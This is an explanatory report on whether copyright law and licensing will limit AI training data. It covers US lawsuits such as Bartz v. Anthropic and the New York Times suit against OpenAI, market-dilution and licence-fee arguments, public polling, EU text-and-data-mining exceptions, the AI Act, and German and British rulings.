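# Will copyright law and licensing restrict the data available for AI training?

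## What does copyright control in AI training, and what does each side want?

Copyright gives the author of a book, article, picture or recording, or whoever has acquired the rights, control over copying it, distributing it, adapting it, and performing or displaying it in public. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music on request, depend on copying millions of these works, and their developers mostly don't ask permission first. The developers use the copies to train models, which are programs that find patterns in examples and use them to produce new material. Rightsholders have responded by suing. The law professor Edward Lee (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, counted 44 lawsuits pending in the United States in July 2025. Eleven months later Keith Kupferschmid (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a coalition of rightsholders,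 put the number filed at over 100 in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*.

As a result of the copyright dispute, developers might have less training data, get it from different sources, or pay more for it. They might also keep all of it and face limits only on what their models may output. Much depends on which acts of copying the law covers, because training a model involves many.

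### One book's path into a model

The public record shows how Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* reached an AI company. Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

Anthropic began acquiring books in early 2021, when Ben Mann, one of its cofounders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company then downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, which are shadow libraries (websites that distribute pirated books or papers). From 2024 it also bought millions of print books, often second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw away the paper. *The Lost Night* was in all three pirated collections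 and among the scanned books. Every download and every scan made a copy, and Anthropic kept the copies in a permanent library whether or not it meant to train on them.

Engineers next chose sets of books for particular models. They made a working copy of each book, then a cleaned copy without page numbers and running headers, then a copy in tokens. Tokens are the numbered units of text a model processes, on average a little shorter than an English word. Training copied the tokenised text so many times that Anthropic said even estimating the total was impractical. At least one of Bartz's four novels went through every phase.

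Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, turns this text into a model that can predict the next token. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a suit by another group of authors, illustrates the procedure with the fragment "drink red wine with". The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, perhaps 35% to "chicken" and 20% to "beef". The training software compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. It repeats this millions of times on different excerpts. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025), training also copies the whole dataset to fast storage and creates temporary copies as the model receives text in batches. Whether the temporary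 copies last long enough to infringe depends on the hardware and software.

The parties disagree about whether a trained model's weights contain copies of the works used to train it. OpenAI maintains that pretraining stores no particular excerpt, though it accepts that a model may memorise a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data, such as the Gettysburg Address. Judge Alsup assumed, without deciding, that Anthropic's models held "compressed" copies of the books. The U.S. Copyright Office says the answer depends on the model and the work. In its view, if a model can produce a passage that the user's prompt did not supply, the passage must exist in the weights in some form, and anyone who copies those weights may infringe, even if they had no part in the training. Users downloaded one version of Meta's freely available Llama 3 model more than six million times in a single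 month.

Finally, copies can appear in a model's output once it is in public use. Bartz and her fellow plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books, and Anthropic had added software to filter the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's expert searched 95 million ChatGPT outputs for passages from the 212 books in its case and found 14 instances, all but two of them 32 words or shorter. These figures come from a defendant, and they measure how often copied text gets past OpenAI's safeguards in ordinary use, not how much the model retains. The plaintiffs' expert tried to extract text with more than 5.3 million prompts, and the longest continuous passage he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*.

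Many products also copy documents when they answer questions. In a process called grounding, the system fetches current documents and adds them to the model's input along with the user's question. This copying occurs even if the developer never trained on the documents, and it particularly worries news publishers.

A rule against copying at one of these points need not bar copying at the others. Judge Alsup held that the training copies and the scans of purchased books were lawful but the pirated library was not. That result pushes developers towards different, more expensive sources but doesn't make any title unavailable. A rule aimed at outputs can leave the training data unrestricted. In a suit over song lyrics, for example, the music publisher Concord and Anthropic agreed to a court order that requires Anthropic to maintain guardrails against infringing outputs. A rule that treated a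 model's weights as copies would be much harder for developers to comply with, because they have no way to remove one novel from a finished model that is as simple as deleting a file from a library.

### What the law protects, and at what price

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas expressed. A biographer owns her paragraphs about John Adams, but not the fact that he was the second American president. OpenAI relies on this distinction when it argues that pretraining extracts only statistical patterns that nobody can own. But a developer has to copy the whole text to extract those patterns, and sometimes it wants the expression itself. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic valued books like Bartz's for their creative expression, for "good writing" of a kind an editor would approve. He also found that the company could have trained without books if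 it had spent more on staff writers, engineers and electricity.

Copyright protects an original text automatically once someone writes it down or saves it, even without registration or a notice. Most text on the web is therefore under copyright, including forum posts and personal blogs. The main exceptions are works whose copyright has expired, documents by the US federal government, and fragments too short or too plain to count as original. An open licence such as Wikipedia's gives permission in advance to use the text under certain conditions, but the text remains under copyright.

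OpenAI says a useful language model needs "hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words". Ten trillion words would fill 100 million novels of 100,000 words each. No company can ask that many authors individually for permission, so the debate centers on legal exceptions and on deals that cover many works at once.

Two kinds of exception matter most. American law has fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying, and judges decide it case by case on four statutory factors:

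1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work copied, for instance whether it is factual or imaginative;
3. the amount and substantiality of what the copier took, measured against the whole work;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Several other jurisdictions have instead written text-and-data-mining exceptions into their copyright statutes. These exceptions permit copying works for automated analysis, but often limit who may do so and for what purpose.

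A developer that copies without an exception or a licence faces damages, and in the United States these can far exceed any loss the owner could prove. The Copyright Act lets a rightsholder choose statutory damages, ordinarily $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The total depends on the number of works, not on how many times the developer copied each one. For the 212 books in the authors' suit against OpenAI, damages would be between $159,000 and $31.8 million, which a company of that size could easily pay. But the plaintiffs want to represent a whole class of authors, and damages for a million eligible books would be between $750 million and $150 billion. The threat is somewhat narrower because an owner must generally have registered the work before the infringement began, and very few people register works such as blog posts.

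### What the camps want

Developers want courts to treat training as fair use, with no duty to ask permission or pay. Predictions of what would happen if they lost vary in severity. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office in 2023 that liability would kill or significantly hamper the development of AI models. OpenAI warned the White House in March 2025 that the race with China would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones lacked fair use. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, makes a milder prediction, that a loss for OpenAI might mean licence fees for future uses and could "affect, delay, or restrict" AI development.

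The national argument has support outside the industry. Lee urged courts and Congress to be cautious, citing China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reports that the US Justice Department backed OpenAI in court in September 2026, arguing that the public benefit of training offsets any competitive harm to publishers.

The record in Bartz v. Anthropic is some evidence against the more drastic forecasts. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on print books after it grew uneasy about using pirated ones. It also asked major publishers about licences in 2024 but let the talks lapse, while another large technology company soon reached a deal with one of them. A developer could therefore pay for books and still compete. This evidence doesn't cover the open web, which has millions of copyright owners, most of whom have no one to negotiate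 for them.

Authors fear that AI will replace them. The Authors Guild and novelists including John Grisham and Jodi Picoult are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The Guild (2026) calls the models "an existential threat" to people who write and publish books, and predicts that machine-written books will flood the market and destroy the incentive for people to write new ones. It wants the court to rule that the companies infringed copyright by pirating books, training on them and trading them with each other. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs could not identify any particular lost sale. But past sales cannot settle the plaintiffs' stronger claim, which is about future harm.

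News publishers fear losing readers as well. The New York Times, in its own suit against the same two companies, argues that they copied its journalism at scale to build commercial substitutes for it. The publishers' trade body, the News/Media Alliance, wants developers to pay whenever they train on its members' content. Visual artists, writers' unions and music groups campaigning in Britain have emphasized consent as much as royalties, TechRadar reported. Film studios have focused on what AI models produce. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025 over pictures of their characters.

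The record companies are further along in selling licenses. In *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech*, the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) counted 27 agreements between AI companies and the music industry by October 2026. Its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, argues that money from these deals reaches creators only while AI companies have to ask permission. So the industry defends the right to refuse partly because it gives them bargaining power.

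Some creators and licensing bodies would accept large-scale training if the money were shared. In a British authors' society survey reported by Publishers Weekly, writers were not necessarily opposed to the use of their work if they had given permission (91%) and were paid fairly (96%). About 81% would welcome a collective licence, under which one body grants permission for many authors and divides the fee among them. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency told the UK Parliament that it was preparing such a licence for text. At the same session, Reema Selhi, speaking for visual artists, cautioned that the agreements image banks and publishers had made so far were content deals rather than copyright licences.

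A levy goes further, because the law sets the payment and the owner can no longer refuse. The British government has said that any new exception could come with such a statutory payment, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The US Copyright Office would rather let the licensing market develop on its own, the law firm Baker Botts noted. A levy might be the more useful of the two arrangements for developers, because it would make data more expensive but keep nearly all of it available.

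### What the public thinks

In the most recent substantial poll on consent, RedBridge Group surveyed 1,524 adult Australian citizens online from 8 to 10 October 2026, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. ARIA, which released the results, paraphrases the main question as whether Australia should keep its rule that AI companies need permission to use Australian creative work, even if some of them then chose to train elsewhere. Among respondents, 78% would keep the rule and 9% would change the law. On payment, InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* reports a YouGov survey of 2,221 British adults in which 67% thought companies should pay creators for what they use and 9% thought they should not.

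Rightsholders commissioned both polls, and the wording of a question can affect the answers. YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2026) surveyed 9,816 British adults on 7 March 2026 and described scraping as extracting work to teach models "how to create similar content". No answer drew a majority. A month earlier, a poll for CCIA, covered in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), asked British voters about models learning from publicly available online content. Supporters led opponents by 14 points.

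People also seem more willing to compromise once they see a specific scheme. Talbot Mills Research's *Consolidated findings* (2026) describes six Australian focus groups in which the standout proposal was a capped fee, modelled on what radio stations pay and distributed to artists. The China argument appears to persuade voters less than officials. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that, in an American survey for a coalition of creative organisations, protecting copyright drew more support than American technological leadership over China.

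When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no American court had ruled on training a generative model. Expectations about whether copyright will restrict training have since moved in both directions. The first two rulings on books, in June 2025, favoured developers on training itself, and rightsholders then pressed harder on piracy and market harm. The British government had preferred to let developers mine any work whose owner had not opted out, but it abandoned that plan in March 2026 after a backlash, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

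## Is training on copyrighted works without permission lawful in the United States?

In June 2025, two federal trial judges in California found that training a language model on books was fair use on the facts before them. The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner in September 2026, but the product in that case was a legal search tool that did not generate new text. The judges disagreed about which kinds of harm count under the law, and none of these decisions binds the New York judge hearing the largest cases.

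### Three rulings on training

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge Alsup assessed each kind of copying separately. In his view, training was clearly fair use. It was "transformative", meaning that it used the works for a new purpose or gave them a new character, which weighs towards fair use on the first factor. He called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes", which OpenAI now quotes in its own defence. Scanning purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic replaced a paper copy it owned with a digital one. Keeping a library of pirated books was not, because each pirated copy took the place of one the company could have bought, which is market harm under the fourth factor. The plaintiffs had not alleged any infringing outputs, so Judge Alsup did not decide how those would have changed the result. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims.

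Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided Kadrey v. Meta two days after Bartz. Thirteen authors had sued over Meta's use of shadow-library books to train its Llama models. He also found training highly transformative, but he treated the downloads as a step towards training, not as a separate wrong. Meta won mainly because the authors had produced almost no evidence about their market. Judge Chhabria thought they could have won by arguing market dilution, the theory that a model harms authors by flooding their market with competing works, even if it copies none of their text. He expected this argument to defeat fair use "in most cases", a prediction cited to the New York court in Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026). His ruling covers only the thirteen authors, and because Meta won, no other judge has to follow what he wrote about dilution.

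A developer can satisfy Judge Alsup's rule by buying its books. Judge Chhabria's theory would be harder to satisfy, because buying a book does not stop a model's output from diluting the market for it, so the developer would need a licence. He expected companies to find a way to pay, so even his approach seems more likely to raise the price of data than to make it unavailable.

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* concerned copying on a much smaller scale. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a court's opinion. A start-up called ROSS wanted to build a rival that answered questions in plain English. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described how contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. Each memo paired a legal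 question with four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant", and the writers drew on thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. ROSS's model learned from these memos to pick relevant passages out of some ten million uncopyrighted opinions. Its answers contained only those passages, not headnotes. The trial judge still found that the questions followed 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

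The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held on 29 September 2026 that ROSS's use of Westlaw's headnotes was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves reasoned that ROSS competed directly with Westlaw by using the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative.

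The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had gone further in 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) quoted his view that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools. Judge Montgomery-Reeves did not mention a training-data market in her summary of the holding. Her stated reason supports an owner whose direct rival trained on its material more firmly than one that lost only a licence fee.

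Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Kevin Madigan (2026) gives the rightsholders' reading in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Dave Hansen, in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), thinks the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect a wording when the idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Before the decision, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes are less creative than most works in the generative AI suits and that ROSS competed more directly with the owner. The first difference helps rightsholders, since novels get stronger protection than headnotes, but the second helps AI companies, since a chatbot that also writes code and plans holidays competes less clearly with a novel than ROSS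 did with Westlaw.

### The evidence against OpenAI and Microsoft

In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is handling suits by news publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). In September 2026 both sides asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, which decides claims without a trial when the facts are not genuinely in dispute. He had not ruled by early December.

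The publishers say ChatGPT repeats their articles. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched 20 million real ChatGPT conversations for those articles and found 24 verbatim matches. It also says that the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, and that their longest matches were 29 and 43 words. Such matches are very rare, but at the same rate a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 of them.

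Both sides also tested whether they could make the models reproduce the articles. OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and the magazine publisher Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models the public cannot use. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' 10.8 million works, and on average less than 4.4% of each work they partly recovered. That would still be up to about 280,000 articles. The tests support the publishers' claim that the models retain some of their text, but they do not show that readers use ChatGPT to get old articles for free.

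OpenAI argues that ChatGPT does not substitute for news sites, citing the economist Avi Goldfarb, who compared individual users' visits to news sites before and after they started using ChatGPT and found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his method but offered no measurements of their own. It adds that the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and that its revenue has grown. Growth is weak evidence, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. The age of the articles is better evidence for OpenAI. More than 95% of the Times works in the suit appeared before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981, so few of them compete for readers of today's news.

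The publishers' own motion focuses on how the companies got the articles. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026), the publishers allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of its Bing search index and ran a secret crawler for OpenAI, and that OpenAI's software stripped out copyright notices. OpenAI replies that it wrote the software to extract readable text from web code, not to remove notices.

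The publishers also challenge ChatGPT's grounding, in which it fetches current web pages. OpenAI says more than 96% of the copies at issue in this claim were short snippets in Bing's search results. It also argues that the publishers gave it an implied licence, because they knew how to block its crawler but at first did not. The Times waited nearly a year. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked in October to file a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo, the foundation thinks training was probably fair use, but fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If Judge Stein agreed, OpenAI would keep its training data but might have to pay for current news or show less of it.

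The authors' case also involves piracy. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, and the authors say it deleted the files in 2022 because of legal concerns. OpenAI argues that the downloads were part of a single transformative use, which is close to Judge Chhabria's approach. It also argues that Judge Alsup was wrong if he meant that such a download can never be fair use. If Judge Stein sides with Judge Alsup on this point, OpenAI could owe damages for old downloads even if he lets it continue training.

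### Does market dilution count as harm?

The authors argue from the purpose of copyright, which is to give people a financial reason to write. If a reader buys a machine-written romance novel instead of a person's, the human author loses a sale and has less reason to write the next book. Judge Chhabria wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution." He thought courts could not ignore an obvious threat to that incentive just because no earlier technology had posed it.

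OpenAI answers that copyright has only ever protected authors from copying, not from competition. A novelist who learned to write from John Grisham's thrillers may take his readers, and he has no claim against her unless she copies his expression. Judge Alsup reasoned the same way when he compared the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. OpenAI also cites the 2015 Google Books decision of the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose precedents bind Judge Stein. Google had scanned millions of books and showed searchers short extracts. The court accepted that some searchers would find the fact they wanted and not buy the book, but it held that such losses generally don't count because copyright doesn't protect facts.

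The writers suing OpenAI distinguish Google Books on the ground that Google's search tool could not write a book. They have a point about scale, since one model can produce more novels in a week than a generation of writing students. OpenAI replies that if copyright law does not recognise a type of loss, the size of that loss is irrelevant. The extracts in Google Books revealed facts, which copyright does not protect, and the judges did not have to consider a machine that produces competing expression. The precedent therefore favours OpenAI but does not settle the question.

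The facts are also in dispute. The Authors Guild cites research finding that the number of new books surged after ChatGPT's release, that books with substantial AI-generated text reached the top of Amazon's Kindle rankings, and that books without such text sold worse as a category. It also has evidence of intent in a post by Tarun Gogineni, who led OpenAI's work on writing quality. He wrote that his "research mission" was to have OpenAI's models write the last two books of George R. R. Martin's series. This matters because Judge Chhabria found no sign that Meta built its model to write competing books.

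OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, found no systematic fall in sales of the plaintiffs' books after ChatGPT appeared. He also compared more than 100 of their titles with books that OpenAI had not trained on and found no significant difference. The second comparison is weak evidence about dilution, because a large number of machine-written novels would reduce sales of every novel in the genre, whether or not it was in the training data. The plaintiffs would also struggle to show this harm because many are famous, and Judge Chhabria himself doubted that AI-generated books would draw many readers away from well-known authors.

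Causation is also a difficulty for the authors, because they maintain that OpenAI could have built a working model without their books. If so, some of the AI-generated text that competes with their books would have appeared anyway, and they have to show how much more it harms them because the model learned from good prose.

The Copyright Office accepted dilution as a form of harm in its May 2025 report, but acknowledged that this was uncharted territory. The Justice Department's statement of 1 September 2026 supports OpenAI. Axios reported that the statement appeals to public benefit, which suggests that the department is weighing that benefit against the harm from dilution rather than rejecting the dilution theory outright. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), the publishers responded that Judge Stein should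 give the statement no weight because the department had ignored both the evidence and the Copyright Office. Judge Stein does not have to follow the Copyright Office or the Justice Department.

William Patry, who wrote a leading copyright treatise, calls the dilution theory "nuts". The law professors Edward Lee, Rebecca Tushnet and Matthew Sag are among those who filed briefs supporting fair use. Several of the 20 briefs that OpenAI has publicised criticise the theory, but OpenAI chose those 20 and included none that supported the publishers, so they are a poor guide to academic opinion overall.

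### Do lost licence fees count?

The authors also say that OpenAI deprived them of licence fees. OpenAI calls this circular, because a copier owes a fee only if the use is unfair, which is what the court has to decide. An owner can always claim to have lost the fee the copier would have paid, so if every missing fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case.

New York's courts limit the problem by counting only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Two Second Circuit precedents show how this works:

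- In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), the court counted lost fees against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. The Copyright Clearance Center, a licensing body, already sold permission for such copies.
- In Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley (2006), a publisher had reproduced concert posters at reduced size in a history of the Grateful Dead. The court found this transformative and held that an owner cannot take over a transformative market just by offering licences in it.

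How the court treats licence fees therefore depends heavily on the first factor. If Judge Stein finds training transformative, Bill Graham helps OpenAI even if a busy licensing market exists. If he sees training as a way to make substitutes for books, Texaco becomes the closer precedent. The authors suing OpenAI count more than 120 publicly disclosed licences between content owners and AI companies, and well over $1 billion in payments for books. The Copyright Clearance Center now also offers AI licences. The payments include compensation for past training, so they are an imperfect measure of what a willing buyer would pay. OpenAI objects that negotiating for any one work would cost far more than the work adds to a model.

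Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as market harm, while Judge Bibas counted them in Ross. The Copyright Office took a middle position, counting lost fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, but not where the barriers to one are insurmountable. Under that approach, large publishers' catalogues would cost more to use, while personal blogs and forum posts might stay free. Each licence developers signed would also strengthen the case against them by helping to show that a market exists.

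Congress could settle both disputes by amending the statute. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in July 2025 that would let copyright owners sue when their works are used for training without their express consent, but the parties in New York are still arguing over the four factors of the existing fair use test.

### Did the developer need this particular work?

A less familiar argument, that the copying lacked a justification, could matter as much as dilution. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court looked for a justification for the copying, such as that it was reasonably necessary to the new purpose. The Authors Guild argues that OpenAI has none, since it could have built a general-purpose model without *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI replies that it needed an enormous volume of text, and it quotes Judge Alsup's reasoning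 that, given such a need, using any one book was about as reasonable as using any other. The issue could depend on whether courts assess necessity for each work or for the whole collection. Nearly all training would fail a work-by-work test, because hardly any single work is necessary to a model trained on trillions of words, but nearly all of it would pass a test of the whole collection.

The same dispute has arisen in Concord v. Anthropic, where music publishers are suing in California over the lyrics to 499 songs. Anthropic says it had no particular need for lyrics, and the publishers argue that this admission defeats its defence (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replies that it collected the lyrics only as a by-product of gathering nearly everything on the public web (PayAuthors, *Anthropic replies that it needed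 essentially all public web text*, 2026).

The publishers also object to lyrics in Claude's answers. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) says Anthropic blames users for those. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that Judge Eumi Lee, at a hearing in October 2026, called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. She had not ruled on fair use by early December. In what appears to be a newer suit, over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

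### Images, video and music

The main suits over other media all challenge training, and most of them also challenge outputs.

| Suit | Filed | Works | What the plaintiffs object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen v. Stability AI | January 2023 | Artists' images | Training, and copies inside the model itself |
| Concord v. Anthropic | October 2023 | Song lyrics | Training, and lyrics in Claude's answers |
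| UMG Recordings v. Suno | June 2024 | Sound recordings | Training a song generator |
| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney | June 2025 | Film and television characters | Training, and pictures of the characters |
| Warner Bros. v. Midjourney | September 2025 | Film, television and comic-book characters | Training, and pictures and videos of the characters |
| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. MiniMax | September 2025 | Film and television characters | Training, and video clips of the characters |

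Andersen could have the widest effect on models that have already been trained. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick refused to dismiss the artists' claim that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, itself contains copies of their work. If they prove it, anyone who distributes the model may be distributing those copies, and filtering the model's outputs would not change that.

The studios have an easier comparison to make than the authors do, because they can put a generated picture of Darth Vader next to the original. Midjourney could comply with an order to stop generating such pictures by blocking the characters. The studios point out that it already blocks violence and nudity.

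## What do copyright laws outside the United States allow?

Copyright exceptions for text and data mining differ widely from country to country. Japan lets companies copy almost any work for data analysis, while Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research. The European Union lets companies copy a work for analysis until its owner objects.

### The European exception and its opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. It defines mining broadly, as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

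- Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Owners cannot opt out, and a contract cannot override the exception.
- Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including profit, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. It does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online.

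Under Article 4, companies can mine a work for free unless its owner opts out. The owner can then refuse or ask for a fee.

The directive predates ChatGPT, and lawyers have disagreed about whether "mining" includes training a model that writes. The most senior legal opinion so far came on 3 November 2026 from Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, in Like Company v. Google, the court's first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, alleges that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and repeated them in Gemini's answers. Szpunar thinks the mining exception generally permits training without payment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

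Szpunar's reasoning would also make it harder to use the American market dilution argument in Europe. Exceptions in EU copyright law must pass a three-step test: they must be confined to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably prejudice its owner. An author could argue that AI training fails the last two steps because it leads to a flood of machine-written books, but *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that training passes all three.

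The court may not rule on any of this. Szpunar advised the judges to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. Like Company also relies on a special right of press publishers that covers only "online use", and he doesn't think training counts as online use. He said some of his views on these questions were provisional. His opinion does not bind the judges, though AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reports that they usually follow such advice and that a judgment was expected within six months.

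German judges have had to decide what makes an opt-out machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that published an index of billions of online images and captions, which developers used to train image generators. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency's website to check that the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, but suggested in passing that ordinary language might count as machine-readable if software could detect it.

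In December 2025, Hamburg's Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION but set a stricter standard for opt-outs. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* explains that the court required a reservation that machines can interpret, not merely detect, and that Kneschke had not shown that the agency's wording met this standard in 2021. The court's reasoning covered only the steps before training.

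The Hamburg standard depends on what software can do at the time of copying, and language models can now read terms of use. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar would accept a reservation made in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages not to fetch, or through Google-Extended, Google's setting for refusing AI uses. He might also accept terms of use if current crawlers reliably understand them. The same terms could therefore have had no effect in 2021 but bind a developer in 2026.

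Another weakness of robots.txt opt-outs is that they apply to a website rather than a work, so a novelist can't edit the file of a site that has posted her chapters. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) supports the opt-out system but wants standardised, machine-readable reservations with clear criteria for when they are valid. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to honour a common robots.txt signal against training, according to Cornelißen, but the signal won't cover grounding.

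Article 4 also requires lawful access. Szpunar reads this as ruling out obvious pirate sites and shadow libraries, and any copying that gets around technical protection. On that reading, European developers would have to buy or license books that they can't lawfully access online, much as Judge Alsup's ruling would require in California.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content.

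These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt, won't bypass paywalls and will avoid websites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent infringers. They also promise to reduce the risk of infringing outputs and to give rightsholders a way to complain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

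The training summary gives authors limited help. Under the Commission's template, developers list their main datasets and, for most companies, the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. They do not have to list individual works, so an author may still be unable to prove that a developer copied her book. The publisher Like Company had this difficulty with its articles.

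Under a French bill proposed by Senator Laure Darcos, a court would presume that a developer had used a work if there were signs that it had, and the developer would have to show otherwise. The bill was due in the National Assembly on 19 November 2026. In *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, Boero (2026) reported that the industry had warned that some models might leave France but had given no examples. The mining exception would remain, but the presumption would expose developers that had ignored opt-outs or used pirated copies, and it might push others to settle because they had kept poor records.

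### Is a trained model itself a copy?

Even where training is lawful, the finished model could infringe if it contains copies of the works. Courts in Munich and London reached different results on this question in November 2025.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by the music-rights society GEMA over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced. According to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), the judges held that memorised lyrics are copies fixed inside the model, and that the model makes further copies when it repeats them in response to simple prompts. The court rejected OpenAI's arguments that its models store statistical patterns rather than songs, and that users are responsible for what they prompt the models to write. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement, disclose information and pay damages.

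Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for training in general. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) argues that the judges confirmed that the mining exception covers training, provided the model doesn't memorise the works. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* likewise argues that the exception covers the copies a developer needs for analysis but not copies that persist in the model. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* reads the ruling as a broader attack on training and criticises the judges for drawing large conclusions from selected screenshots. The narrower reading still leaves developers with a practical problem, because they can't know before training exactly which passages a model will memorise.

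In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty claimed that the training infringed its copyright, but it dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts at issue. The High Court therefore did not decide whether a company may train on copyrighted pictures in Britain.

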